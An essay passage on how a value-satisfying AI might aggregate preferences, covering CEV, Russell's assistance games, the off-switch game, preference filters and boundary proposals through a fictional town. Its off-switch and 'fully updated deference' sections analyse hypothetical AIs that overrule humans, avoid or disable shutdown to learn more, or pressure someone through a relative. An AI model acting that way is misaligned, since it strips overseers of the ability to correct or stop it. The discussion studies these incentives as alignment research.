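This exit offers Cleo more than any other version of a value-satisfying AI so far, but she can't use it alone, because the AI shuts down only if humanity's combined wishes are against it. Arbital argues that a small minority with strong feelings could still block some things. A few committed vegans should be enough to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting them once a superintelligence could supply whatever else they wanted. Cleo's refusal is less likely to block the AI, because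 Ana would lose a great deal if it shut down. Enough of the people who now want the AI's help would have to want it less, or change their minds, once they knew more.

People could also stop the AI before it starts. Yudkowsky held that the programmers must not adjust a running CEV to get the result they like, but may refuse to go ahead: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He considered appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. In a more elaborate check described on Arbital, the AI first extrapolates everyone, and then extrapolates the project's contributors, who can accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down. People who think an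 AI should not exist seldom help build it, so Cleo would have no part in this vote.

### Disagreeing with the result

When Yudkowsky answered a question about what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV, he first suggested that silence would be a reasonable reply, since arguing with your own extrapolated volition is silly and might lead you to reject a good answer. But he added that people might also disagree because their own volition differs from humanity's or because the extrapolation is wrong. He said that a CEV has no moral authority and that nobody has any duty to change their opinion to match it. He also thought a CEV should "shut up and help" rather than argue, because arguing would harm people, who need to work out their own philosophy.

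This gives Ben complete freedom of opinion and would spare him the endless persuasion he would face from a maximiser, but it gives him no say in what happens. If the AI is going to act anyway, he may prefer one that argues, since he could at least hear its reasons and point out a mistake.

A second questioner, who later called himself a pure libertarian, worried that an AI following a majority's extrapolated wishes could coerce a minority. He asked why people could not at least have inalienable rights over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn of such a right only from the people who believe in it, because it is not recorded anywhere else. If most people did not share the belief even after extrapolation, the believers might lose. He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a system that allows coercion. But he was not sure that it is correct, and he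 thought that a programmer who wrote in a bill of rights would be taking over the world. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights without a programmer writing one in.

Yudkowsky's caution is easier to accept for some rights than for others. A programmer who built in a right to own land would be settling a dispute that affects everyone. A right to refuse treatment for your own hip has little effect on other people, so his worry about taking over the world seems weaker there. He preferred to start with the collective partly because it could later choose to give individuals the last word, and Ben's right to refuse would depend on that choice.

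### An AI that is unsure what people want

Russell's proposal doesn't rely on an extrapolated version of humanity. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, summarised the three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019): the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that machines should be built this way because people can't necessarily put their values into words, so machines have to respond to those values whatever they are.

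In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell denied that AI built to satisfy human preferences would end human autonomy. People do not want to become so dependent on machines that they lose their abilities, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes decline to help. It might refuse to tie your shoelaces, as parents do when it is time for a child to learn. He called a future without purpose a disaster, like the one in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), where a machine looks after everybody and nobody has anything useful to do.

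The shoelace example supports the idea that a value-satisfying AI can leave things undone. But it also raises a concern about who decides, because the child wants help and the parent withholds it for the child's good. An AI that followed the example might refuse to help Ana as well as leave Ben alone, and both decisions would depend on its estimate of what they want in the long run.

Russell also said that the machine doesn't need a self-protection rule like the one in Asimov's laws. Its only reason to keep running would be that people benefit from its existence. If it came to believe that people would be better off without it, by their own preferences, it would have no reason to keep running. That might comfort Cleo, although the AI would also count Ana's preferences.

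### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) puts the idea into a small model. A robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what an action is worth to her. It can act at once, bypassing human control, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the proposed action is to mend Ben's hip. Its value to him includes how much he would mind the help. The AI thinks that it is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, compared with leaving him alone. Acting at once is worth

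0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If Ben never makes a mistake, he will allow the treatment when it is good for him and refuse it when it is bad. Deferring to him is therefore worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the AI asks Ben, and if he says no, it stops. The four extra points are the expected harm that his refusals prevent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never does better by bypassing her, and does strictly worse if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. Even if the AI were 99 per cent sure the treatment would be good for Ben, asking him would be worth 9.9 and acting at once would be worth 9.8.

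This view depends on the refusal carrying information. If Ben decided by tossing a coin, deferring to him would be worth only the average of acting and switching off, so the AI would do better to choose one of those itself. An AI that is unsure what Ben wants would treat his refusal as evidence that the treatment would be bad for him. That seems a much better basis for coexistence than treating it as just an obstacle, as a maximiser already certain of its goal would.

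But people do make mistakes. Suppose that Ben chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the treatment would be good for him or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than the 2 points from acting at once only when *e* is below 0.4. Above that, the AI treats him without asking, and even if he refused, it would still think that the treatment was probably good for him. For example, if he is wrong 45 per cent of the time, he rightly refuses a bad treatment in 22 out of 100 possible cases and wrongly refuses a good one in 27.

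The threshold of 0.4 is also the AI's own chance of being wrong if it goes ahead. In general, when the stakes are equal on both sides and the AI leans towards acting, it defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it becomes 90 per cent sure that the treatment would be good, it defers to Ben only if he is wrong less than one time in ten. At 99 per cent, he must be wrong less than one time in a hundred. So the more confident the AI is, the more reliable it must judge a refuser to be, or it will overrule them.

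Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that overruling people was sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool by himself should not give him an off switch. They added that this would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the reason for overruling the toddler is his limited reasoning. This distinction protects Ben from being overruled by a machine of roughly human ability, but to a far more capable machine, his reasoning might look rather like the toddler's.

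They also studied a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The chance that she allows an action worth *U* is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. If *β* is 5, she chooses wrongly about 12 per cent of the time when ten points are at stake and about 45 per cent of the time when only one is. If the odds are again 0.6 and 0.4, an AI would ask Ben before mending his hip but would rearrange his kitchen without asking. Much of a person's life consists of small decisions, so an AI that overruled only those could still end up controlling most of that life.

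Later work still links a robot's deference to its uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) repeats the warning that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. It does not prove that uncertainty is enough.

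Engineers might try to protect Ben by making the AI permanently less sure than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many options. Protecting Ben this way would therefore give Ana worse help.

### When the AI has nothing left to learn

As an AI learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the example of an AI that has narrowed what people want to two equally likely possibilities and sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. The AI could pursue a compromise that would score 4 whichever possibility was true. The programmers know what they want, and would score 6 if they switched the AI off and carried on without it. If these were the only options, the AI should let them switch it off. But it could score 10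 by avoiding the shutdown, watching people until it knew which possibility was true, and then pursuing that one.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They wrote that if the robot had other sources, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

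An AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown long before it has finished learning, if it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to do better without human control. Making the AI believe that it can't learn from people does not help, as Arbital explains. The AI defers because it expects people's behaviour to reflect what they want, which means it can learn by watching them. Without that expectation, it has no reason to defer.

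How bad this is depends on what the AI has learned. If it has correctly learned how much Ben values his independence, it will leave him alone without his having to refuse again. But its makers may have given it the wrong range of possible values to learn from. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour and may be eager to ask people about it, but their answers will not make it reconsider whether to make paperclips.

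The same thing could happen to Ben on a smaller scale. Suppose the AI's makers assumed people refuse help only out of fear, pride or ignorance. The AI would watch him carefully and might conclude, with great confidence, that he was proud. Every further refusal would fit that conclusion, so refusing again would have no more effect than staying silent.

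## The view that some preferences should not count

An AI that learned what everyone in town wanted would learn that Dov wants Ana to suffer. If it added his wish to all the others, it would have a reason to hurt her. With the four original residents, that reason is too weak to matter, because harming Ana totals 19 and having no AI totals 25. But if two more people with Dov's scores moved to town, harming Ana would have the highest total, at 39, compared with 35 for having no AI and 28 for voluntary help.

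This kind of hatred is real. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes laboratory games, including one called Joy of Destruction, in which people show that they are willing to make others worse off at a cost to themselves. One way to deal with such preferences is to filter them out before adding up everyone's preferences. Dov's hatred would then have no effect on the total, however many people shared it. The filter is difficult to define because it must not also exclude the preferences of Cleo, who wishes nobody any harm.

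### Harsanyi's argument from goodwill

As a utilitarian, the economist John Harsanyi thought, roughly, that the right choice is the one that gives people the most of what they want, counting everyone equally. But in 1977 he proposed excluding preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) sets out his argument, which is that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards Dov is a reason to help him get most of what he wants, but it can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Ana out of spite. Harsanyi wrote that such a person still belongs to the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". Dov's wish to be rid of a toothache, for example, would still count as much as anybody's.

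The argument depends on goodwill being the reason for adding up preferences, but Harsanyi had earlier given a different reason. In 1953 he derived utilitarianism from the choice a self-interested person would make without knowing who they would be. Suppose this person has an equal chance of being Ana, Ben, Cleo or any of the three Dovs. Harming Ana gives them 39 ÷ 6 = 6.5 points on average, while having no AI gives them about 5.8. They would accept one chance in six of being Ana in exchange for three chances in six of being a Dov. This derivation gives no reason to exclude malice. Chang replies that nobody has to accept this choice as the test of a moral principle, and that we could instead ask what an observer equally concerned for everyone would want. That is a fair reply, but it means that the filter rests on a moral view and does not follow from adding up preferences alone.

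Another utilitarian, the philosopher R. M. Hare, saw no need for a filter because he thought that hatred in real life is never strong enough to outweigh the suffering of its victims. He accepted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews did outweigh all their suffering, people ought to satisfy it, but said that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. Chang points out that a larger number of Nazis with weaker desires would produce the same total. A machine that served billions of people would often deal with large numbers. For example, a million strangers who had seen a woman's worst moment online might each mildly want to see her humiliated.

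Russell has suggested giving harmful preferences less weight instead of leaving them out. Quanta Magazine reported his gut feeling that programmers could do this successfully. If the AI counts each Dov's points at a tenth of their value, it takes 23 Dovs instead of three to make harming Ana the best outcome. As Chang says of discounts in general, enough haters could always outweigh the discount, so the weight has to be zero.

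### Ignoring a wish and forbidding an act

A rule against harming people would also protect Ana, and the AI could follow it without judging anyone's motives. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, distinguished rules like this, which exclude outcomes however well they satisfy people's preferences overall, from filters, which exclude some preferences before the rest are added up. He preferred filters because, he argued, a government that gives weight to people's wish to degrade someone insults that person even if it never acts on the wish.

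Whether Dov's preference counts can also change what the AI does. Suppose the AI may not harm Ana, and Cleo minds it slightly less than before, scoring 8 without it and 1 with it. If Dov counts, having no AI totals 23 and voluntary help totals 22, so the AI shuts down. If he doesn't, the totals are 18 and 19, and it stays. Dov likes having no AI because Ana struggles without it, so counting his preference would deprive her of help, even though the AI would never physically harm her.

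Goodin hoped to justify filtering preferences by appealing to what people themselves want. If Dov is ashamed of hating Ana, he would prefer the AI to ignore the hatred. People might also agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else did the same. But the Dov in the table isn't ashamed, and he would gain nothing from the agreement, because nobody else's score depends on how he fares. Goodin also argued that a sadist's own wishes imply that public policy should respect his victims' dignity, because he needs them to have it. Otherwise he would get as much out of kicking a dog. This argument works only for someone who wants to humiliate people, whereas Dov would be satisfied if Ana had an illness such as shingles.

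To apply any filter of this kind, the AI has to know why people have the preferences they do. Suppose a man wants his brother's restaurant to fail because the brother cheated him, and the owner of the restaurant across the street wants it to fail because it competes with hers. An AI that saw only their scores could not tell which of them to ignore. If it asked, the cheated man would have good reason to hide his spite by claiming that he was thinking of opening a restaurant himself.

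Suppose the AI can tell. These are the totals for the original four residents, first counting everyone and then ignoring some of them.

| Outcome | Everyone | Without Dov | Without Dov or Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| AI helps those who accept and leaves Ben alone | 22 | 19 | 18 |
| AI helps everyone, Ben included | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| AI leaves Ben alone and harms Ana as Dov wishes | 19 | 9 | 8 |

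If Dov's preferences are not counted, harming Ana ranks last. But shutting down the AI still wins, 20 to 19, because Cleo loses nine points when it runs and Ana gains only eight. The AI keeps running only if its makers find a reason to ignore Cleo's preferences as well.

### Dworkin's wider filter

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that only personal preferences should count. As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he distinguished these, which are about what you do or get yourself, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Chang quotes his example of a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin's rule excludes kind preferences as well as malicious ones, because both are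 about other people.

Dworkin's reason was that everyone has a right to equal concern. In a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books, he explained that equal concern does not always mean equal shares. If a disease is killing one of your children and making the other uncomfortable, you do not show equal concern by tossing a coin for the last dose of the drug. But he thought equal concern ruled out letting people's chances depend on how well others like them. Suppose the AI has time to build either a workshop for Ana, worth six points to her, or a greenhouse for her neighbour Eve, worth five to Eve. If Eve has three friends who would each gain a point from seeing her pleased, the greenhouse is worth eight points in total and the workshop only six. Dworkin called this double counting, because Eve's wish counts once through her and again through her friends.

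H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, answered that ignoring the friends would be undercounting, since their pleasure is their own and the AI has counted each of them only once. Dworkin later said that the phrase was only meant to summarise his argument, which was about political beliefs. Someone who adds up preferences because they think everyone's deserve equal weight must think that a Nazi is wrong to want Jews' preferences to count for less. Dworkin claimed that such a person can't consistently treat the Nazi's wish as just another preference to satisfy. Chang doubts that this is a contradiction, since you can think a belief false and still count the wishes of people who hold it. But he agrees that counting the Nazi's wish would be awkward, because a theory of equal concern would then produce unequal treatment whenever enough people wanted it.

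Ignoring kindness can also lead to a bad result when everyone agrees. Suppose a mother and daughter both want the daughter to have the only ticket to a concert, though the mother would enjoy the concert slightly more. An AI that counted only personal preferences would give the ticket to the mother, against the wishes of both. Chang would prevent this by letting unanimous preferences override the filter.

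Cleo has no such protection, because Ana disagrees with her. If her wish is external, the AI ignores it and stays, by 18 to 10. Dworkin's filter therefore excludes an objector's wish just as it excludes a sadist's. He didn't think external preferences were bad in themselves, and wrote in a reply to readers' letters in The New York Review of Books that nobody could be a liberal without having some. He argued that popularity does not make a policy more just. A fair welfare programme is equally fair where most people oppose it. On this view, Cleo may well be right that no AI should govern people, but she has to show it by argument, and it makes no difference how many people agree with her or how much they mind.

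That would be reasonable to tell a citizen who could take her argument to a court or a parliament. But it offers Cleo little if the AI only adds up scores, because it wouldn't consider her argument, however good. She would have to convince the AI's makers before they turned it on.

### Whether Cleo's wish is about her own life

Cleo could reply that her wish isn't purely external, because she too would have to live in a world the AI governs. A woman who objects to living under a king is thinking partly of herself, even if the king never troubles her.

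Chang notes that Dworkin did not define the goods that a personal preference can be about. If the definition is broad enough, every external preference becomes personal. Dov, for example, could say that a miserable neighbour is a good he enjoys. Chang suggests that Dworkin may have meant only sensory or physical experiences. That definition would exclude Dov's wish, and Cleo's too, as long as the AI kept out of her way. But it would also exclude most of what Ben cares about. If the AI mended his hip while he slept, he would feel no change except a better hip, and his wish to manage without help would not count.

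It seems better to divide each wish into parts, as Chang does with pornography. A wish not to come across it in public is about one's own life and should count, but a wish that nobody else look at it should not. Similarly, the AI could count Cleo's wish that no machine make decisions about her and ignore her wish that none advise Ana. If the AI ignores Dov, the other residents gain eight points from voluntary help, so it shuts down only if more than eight of Cleo's nine points are about her own life.

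Dworkin's filter could also exclude the preferences of people who refuse help. He said that a person's preference for having less of something on condition that others have more should not count, because it depends on a view about other people. Chang objects that this would give governments a reason to push ascetics to consume more and to stop environmentalists recycling. It would be just as bad for Ben if he refused treatment because he believes that nobody should come to depend on machines, since the AI could discard his refusal as a political opinion and treat his hip anyway. Chang would ignore people's convictions only where they want to impose them on others, and would count their wishes about their own lives whatever convictions those come from, including Ben's refusal.

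### Envy, rank and malice

The AI's makers could return to Harsanyi's original list of excluded preferences, which covers malice but not Cleo's objection. But by 1988 Harsanyi himself had endorsed Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences, including kind ones.

But people can do each other the same damage without malice. Chang describes a white man who is glad when black people succeed but gladder when white people do. If enough people feel as he does, an AI that adds up their scores will favour white people. Others want someone to suffer because they think he deserves it. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about alignment, has raised this case as an objection to settling conflicts by bargaining.

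Envy was also on Harsanyi's list, and it is hard to separate from ordinary ambition. Take two violinists, Vera and Will, who care about how well their own lives are going and also about being ahead of each other. Write *a* for how well Vera's life is going and *b* for Will's. Their scores are

Vera: *a* + *k*(*a* − *b*)

Will: *b* + *m*(*b* − *a*)

where *k* and *m* measure how much each of them cares about the gap. If they care equally, the two gaps cancel and the total is *a* + *b*. No change in their ranking can raise it, because whatever one gains in rank the other loses. The AI could find both of them better teachers, but they would end up where they started relative to each other, with more practice to do.

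If Vera cares more about the gap than Will does, the total is

(1 + *k* − *m*)*a* + (1 − *k* + *m*)*b*.

With *k* at 1.5 and *m* at 0, the total is 2.5*a* − 0.5*b*. The AI can now raise it by making Will's life worse, even if Vera's life gets no better. Russell made the same observation in *Human Compatible*. He thought it reasonable for machines to ignore the wish to see others suffer, but pride and envy have the same mathematical effect.

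The AI could set *k* and *m* to zero for everyone. This would protect Will, but it would also ignore something that many people care about a great deal. Harsanyi's 1992 paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* includes social status among the things people want to have in fact, not just believe they have. So the AI could not satisfy both violinists by letting each think they led the orchestra, and it might do better to interest Will in the viola.

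### Someone whose wants have no limit

A person can take everything from others without wishing them any harm. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose the AI has a hundred hours of help to give. Ana gains one point an hour for the first eight hours and then needs nothing more. Max gains three points an hour for as long as the help lasts. An AI that maximised total points would give Max all hundred hours, because each hour it gave Ana instead would lower the total by at least two points. Filtering out malice or external preferences would not change this, since everything Max wants is for himself.

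Rescaling would change it. The AI gives each person 0 for their worst available outcome and 10 for their best, with everything else in proportion. If *u* is the original score, the new one is

10 × (*u* − worst) ÷ (best − worst).

Max reaches 10 only if he gets all hundred hours, so each hour is now worth 0.1 points to him. Ana goes from 0 to 10 with eight hours, so each of those is worth 1.25 points to her. She therefore gets her eight hours, and Max gets the other ninety-two. Max can't increase his share by multiplying all his numbers by a thousand, because the rescaling cancels out the multiplication.

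The drawback of rescaling is that weak feelings now count as much as strong ones. A man who cares only whether the town hall is blue or green has as much weight in choosing the colour as Ana has in a decision about her health. Rescaling also helps Dov, because his original scores run from 3 to 10 and are stretched to fill the whole range. The total for harming Ana rises from 19 points to 21, the same as for voluntary help. Having no AI still has the highest total, at about 25.

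Forbidding the AI to harm Ana makes the result even odder. Dov's only remaining scores are 5 without an AI and 3 with one, which rescaling turns into 10 and 0. Having no AI now totals 30, against 21 for voluntary help. Dov's mild preference that Ana struggle now counts as much as her own wish for help, only because the AI may no longer do anything worse to her. An AI that rescaled people's scores would therefore have an even greater need to filter out malice.

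### Who writes the filter

The obvious objection is that whoever writes the filter imposes their own morality on everyone else. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about programmers who write a bill of rights. But an AI without a filter also follows a moral view, since it counts a point of Dov's pleasure in Ana's pain as much as a point of her relief from it. Its makers can't avoid choosing a moral view, but they can choose a filter that assumes less, and a filter for malice assumes much less than Dworkin's. Most people could accept that the AI will not serve their hatreds if it will not serve their enemies' either, but many religious people would reject Dworkin's filter because it gives no weight to their wishes about how others live.

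The makers might not need to filter out hostile wishes if those wishes disappeared once people understood more. Harsanyi thought that morality should go by informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. If Dov hates Ana because he wrongly thinks she poisoned his dog, the truth would remove his reason for hating her, but if she did poison it, knowing the facts won't end his hatred. Harsanyi does not seem to have relied on better information to remove hostile preferences, since in 1977 he excluded malicious preferences as well as mistaken ones.

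Yudkowsky hoped that in CEV people's hatreds would tend to cancel out while their affections added up. That might work for two nations that hate each other, but it would not help a small minority that almost everyone dislikes. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a minority, whose mere presence upsets a prejudiced majority.

Moral convictions about other people are harder to deal with than hatred. Dworkin's filter removes a racist's preference about other people's lives, but it also removes that of an abolitionist who is neither a slave nor a slave owner. Dworkin could reply that the slaves' own wishes still count, and that slavery is wrong whatever outsiders think of it. This reply works as long as the AI counts everyone the convictions protect, but the AI may not count animals. Arbital predicted that a few committed vegans would be enough to protect animals under CEV. Under Dworkin's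 filter, the vegans' wish would not count, and animals would be safe only if the AI's makers had decided to count them too.

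## The view that each person's own life should be off limits

Filtering out malicious and meddling wishes would not be enough to protect Ben. Suppose surgeons would learn so much from mending his hip that a thousand other patients would each gain a point, while Ben would drop from 8 to 1. The patients don't hate Ben or care how he lives. They only want to walk better, so their wishes all count, and the AI operates on him.

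Many people would say the AI should never have done this sum. It is Ben's hip, so he decides, and what others might gain is irrelevant. On this view, everyone has a protected sphere of matters in their own life that only they may decide. The AI may pursue its goal in any way that stays out of people's spheres.

### Constraints and heavy weights

The AI's makers could try to protect Ben by giving refusals extra weight, but enough people could still override it, just as they could override a discount on hatred. If the makers counted his loss a thousand times, more than 7,000 patients would still outweigh it. A constraint removes the operation from the AI's options before the AI adds anything up, so the number of patients makes no difference. In the residents' table, constraints would remove forced help for Ben and harm to Ana, leaving the AI to choose between the other two outcomes.

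Even an infinite weight would not amount to a constraint. Suppose the town council is about to force treatment on five other refusers, but will drop the plan if the AI operates on Ben, whom the council blames for encouraging them. An AI that tried above all to minimise forced treatments would operate on Ben, because one forced treatment is fewer than five. An AI under a constraint would leave him alone and look for another way to stop the council. Nozick, in the book that introduced the utility monster, called the policy of minimising violations a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. He thought of rights as limits on what each agent may do, because people lead separate lives. If Ana has a tooth out to avoid worse pain later, she both suffers and benefits. When the AI operates on Ben for the patients' sake, he suffers and they benefit, and no larger person made up of all of them comes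 out ahead.

Constraints are harder to apply when the AI can't be sure what its actions will do. Any delivery van it sends out might knock Ben down. If the AI may not take any risk of injuring him, it can't send out vans. If it may take a one-in-a-million risk each time, after a million deliveries there is a 63 per cent chance that it has injured him at least once. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and it is hard to see how they could do that without considering what the deliveries are worth. Nozick also left open whether it would be right to break a constraint to prevent a catastrophe.

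### Sen's paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that even very small protected spheres can conflict with the seemingly harmless principle that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* gives the example of two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. One, a prude, would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from knowing that the prude had to.

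The same thing can happen with an AI's help. Suppose Cleo and Ana each have a bad knee, and there are three possible outcomes:

- *x*: the AI treats only Cleo.
- *y*: the AI treats only Ana.
- *z*: the AI treats nobody.

Cleo ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. She would prefer that nobody use the machine, but if one of them must, she would rather do it herself, because she trusts herself not to become dependent on it. Ana, who is more zealous here than in the residents' table, ranks them *x*, *y*, *z*. She wants her knee treated, but she wants even more to see Cleo treated and forced to admit that the machine is useful.

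Now let each woman decide about her own knee, and let the AI also respect anything they agree on.

1. The only difference between *x* and *z* is whether the AI treats Cleo. That is her decision, and she prefers *z*, so *z* ranks above *x*.
2. The only difference between *y* and *z* is whether the AI treats Ana. That is her decision, and she prefers *y*, so *y* ranks above *z*.
3. Both women prefer *x* to *y*, so *x* ranks above *y*.

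The ranking is circular, with *y* above *z*, *z* above *x*, and *x* above *y*, so whichever outcome the AI picks, another ranks above it. No utility function can fit this ranking, for the same reason that none can fit the woman's circular tastes in pizza.

Sen proved the general result that no rule for ranking outcomes can always avoid a circle if it meets three conditions. The conditions are that the rule works whatever preferences people have, follows unanimous preferences, and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each.

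The circle depends on people having preferences about each other's lives. If Ben took Cleo's place, he would put *x* last and would not care whether the AI treated Ana. He and Ana would then disagree about *x* and *y*, so the third step would fail and *y* would rank first. We could avoid the paradox by dropping the requirement that the rule work for all preferences, and either hoping that nobody is meddlesome or filtering out the preferences of those who are.

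Sen thought that unanimity should give way. In 1976 he pointed out that people can have a preference without wanting it to count. If Ana wants Cleo treated but accepts that it is Cleo's business, the AI can ignore that preference. The two women's agreement on *x* over *y* then doesn't count, and the AI treats only Ana. Only one of them needs to be tolerant in this way, but if neither is, the circle returns.

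In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard dropped the requirement that people's rights be unconditional. He proposed that people lose a right when using it would only leave them with something they like less. If Cleo insists on *z* over *x*, Ana will use her own right to move from *z* to *y*, which Cleo likes least. Cleo therefore does better to waive her right, and the AI treats only Cleo. This is reasonable if Cleo chooses to waive it herself, but an AI that knew her preferences could work out that waiving it would be better for her and treat her without asking.

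Nozick rejected the assumption that rights rank outcomes. On his account, people exercise their rights by fixing some facts about the world, and a collective ranking applies only to what remains open. Cleo decides that the AI will not treat her, and Ana decides that it will treat Ana, which leaves only *y*. Both women would prefer *x*, but the AI may not impose it on them. This reply fits best with the idea of a constraint, and it means that the AI must sometimes allow an outcome that everyone likes less than another. That seems acceptable here, since the women agree on *x* only because Cleo wants to keep Ana away from the machine and Ana wants to see Cleo proved wrong.

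### Neighbours who collect paperclips

*Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) looked to the habits that help people in liberal societies live together, rather than to a ranking of outcomes. Clippy is alignment writers' nickname for an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith noted that a strict utilitarian with enough power would be just as deadly, because the matter in human bodies could produce more pleasure in another form. He thought decent people, unlike either of these, give some weight to what others want just because they want it, and don't take over other people's lives merely because they would run them differently.

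Carlsmith imagined a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens and garages. A utilitarian might regret the waste, but a liberal would leave them alone as long as they broke no laws and hurt no one. Carlsmith called the wish to control what people do in their own space a meddling preference. He argued that most theories of what makes the world good are meddling in this sense, because they concern the whole world, including everyone's garden. A value-satisfying AI that adds up scores would have the same problem with Ben.

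Roger Dearnaley, replying to Carlsmith, argued that the conflict is exaggerated, because personal freedom is one of the values such an AI would count. That would help Ben in most cases, but the thousand patients could still outweigh him.

Carlsmith thought there were limits on what people may do in their own space. They may not torture a child in their living room, or torture minds that can suffer, if it becomes possible to create them on a home computer. He observed that good reasons for entering someone's space often involve a violation already happening there. If a traveller woke up among peaceful aliens who felt no pain and devoted all their resources to paperclips, he thought the traveller should mostly leave them alone. He warned that the more kinds of disagreement we allow to justify force, the more we are asking either for violence or for everyone to have the same values.

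The paperclip collectors might also grow rich by honest trade until they owned most of the world. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he distinguished it from an invasion. Cleo could lose in the same way if the residents who accepted the AI's help prospered and gradually bought up the town. Nobody would have crossed her fence, but she would be living in the kind of place she had hoped to prevent.

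Liberal habits also developed among people of roughly equal strength. If Ben's neighbour kept moving the fence, Ben could take him to court, or at least make his life unpleasant. Neither would work against a superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks humans and AIs may have comparable power for some time, which would give both a practical reason to respect boundaries. Once AIs became much more powerful, Ben would depend entirely on the AI having the right goal.

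### Boundaries that a machine could detect

If the AI's goal has to contain the boundaries, someone must define them. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) called boundaries a concept missing from the basic assumptions of game theory and bargaining theory. His examples across the series include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. He wanted to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. *agent membranes and formalizing safety* explains the difference with the example of a bacterium, whose boundary you can respect just by leaving its membrane intact, without knowing what, if anything, it prefers.

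This would help Ben because it would not depend on the AI understanding him. An AI that wrongly believed he refused help out of pride would still have to keep out of his life.

In Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, a boundary is an approximate version of what statisticians call a Markov blanket. This is a layer that separates an inside from an outside, so that the outside affects the inside only by way of the layer. The central condition is roughly

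*I*(inside next ; outside now | inside now, layer now) ≈ 0,

where *I* measures how much the state of the outside still tells you about what will happen inside, once you know the present state of the inside and the layer. For a person, the layer might include the skin, eyes and ears. A surgeon who reaches past it breaks the condition. The condition is only approximate because real boundaries leak: skin, for example, lets heat and X-rays through.

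David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who works on systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, took up the idea in a plan quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. Under the plan, AI systems would verifiably meet a list of safety conditions, including one against violating people's natural boundaries, but would not need to value humans for their own sake.

The definition does not protect Ben from persuasion that he hears. When the AI gets his daughter to mention his hip after he has fallen on the stairs, the AI's influence reaches him only through the layer, as the definition requires. A stricter definition could count some kinds of speech as violations, but it would have to separate honest advice from manipulation, which is the problem that a physical boundary seemed to avoid.

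*A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (Cederborg, 2024) argues that even a perfect boundary around a person could fail to protect them. Cederborg imagines an AI that wants to hurt a man called Steve but will not cross his boundary. The AI will do nothing that affects what Steve does or experiences, and it has no access to information from inside the boundary. It could still create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, without ever telling him. Someone who knew Steve before the AI existed and wants to hurt him could tell the AI which minds to create.

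The designers could ban this trick, but Cederborg argues that they could only ban the tricks they had thought of, and the AI is cleverer than they are. He compared the task to building a box that a superintelligence wants to get out of. It would be safer to make sure the AI never wants to hurt Steve. Cederborg therefore wants the boundary to include the choice of which preferences about Steve the AI adopts.

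### A say in what the AI wants for you

Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) requires that each person have meaningful influence over the AI's preferences about them. Its example is Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the sort of person who likes it. Everyone else wants him to stop being that sort of person, and they all agree that everyone feels equally strongly. Nobody has a view about autonomy or majority rule, and the AI can change Dave without side effects.

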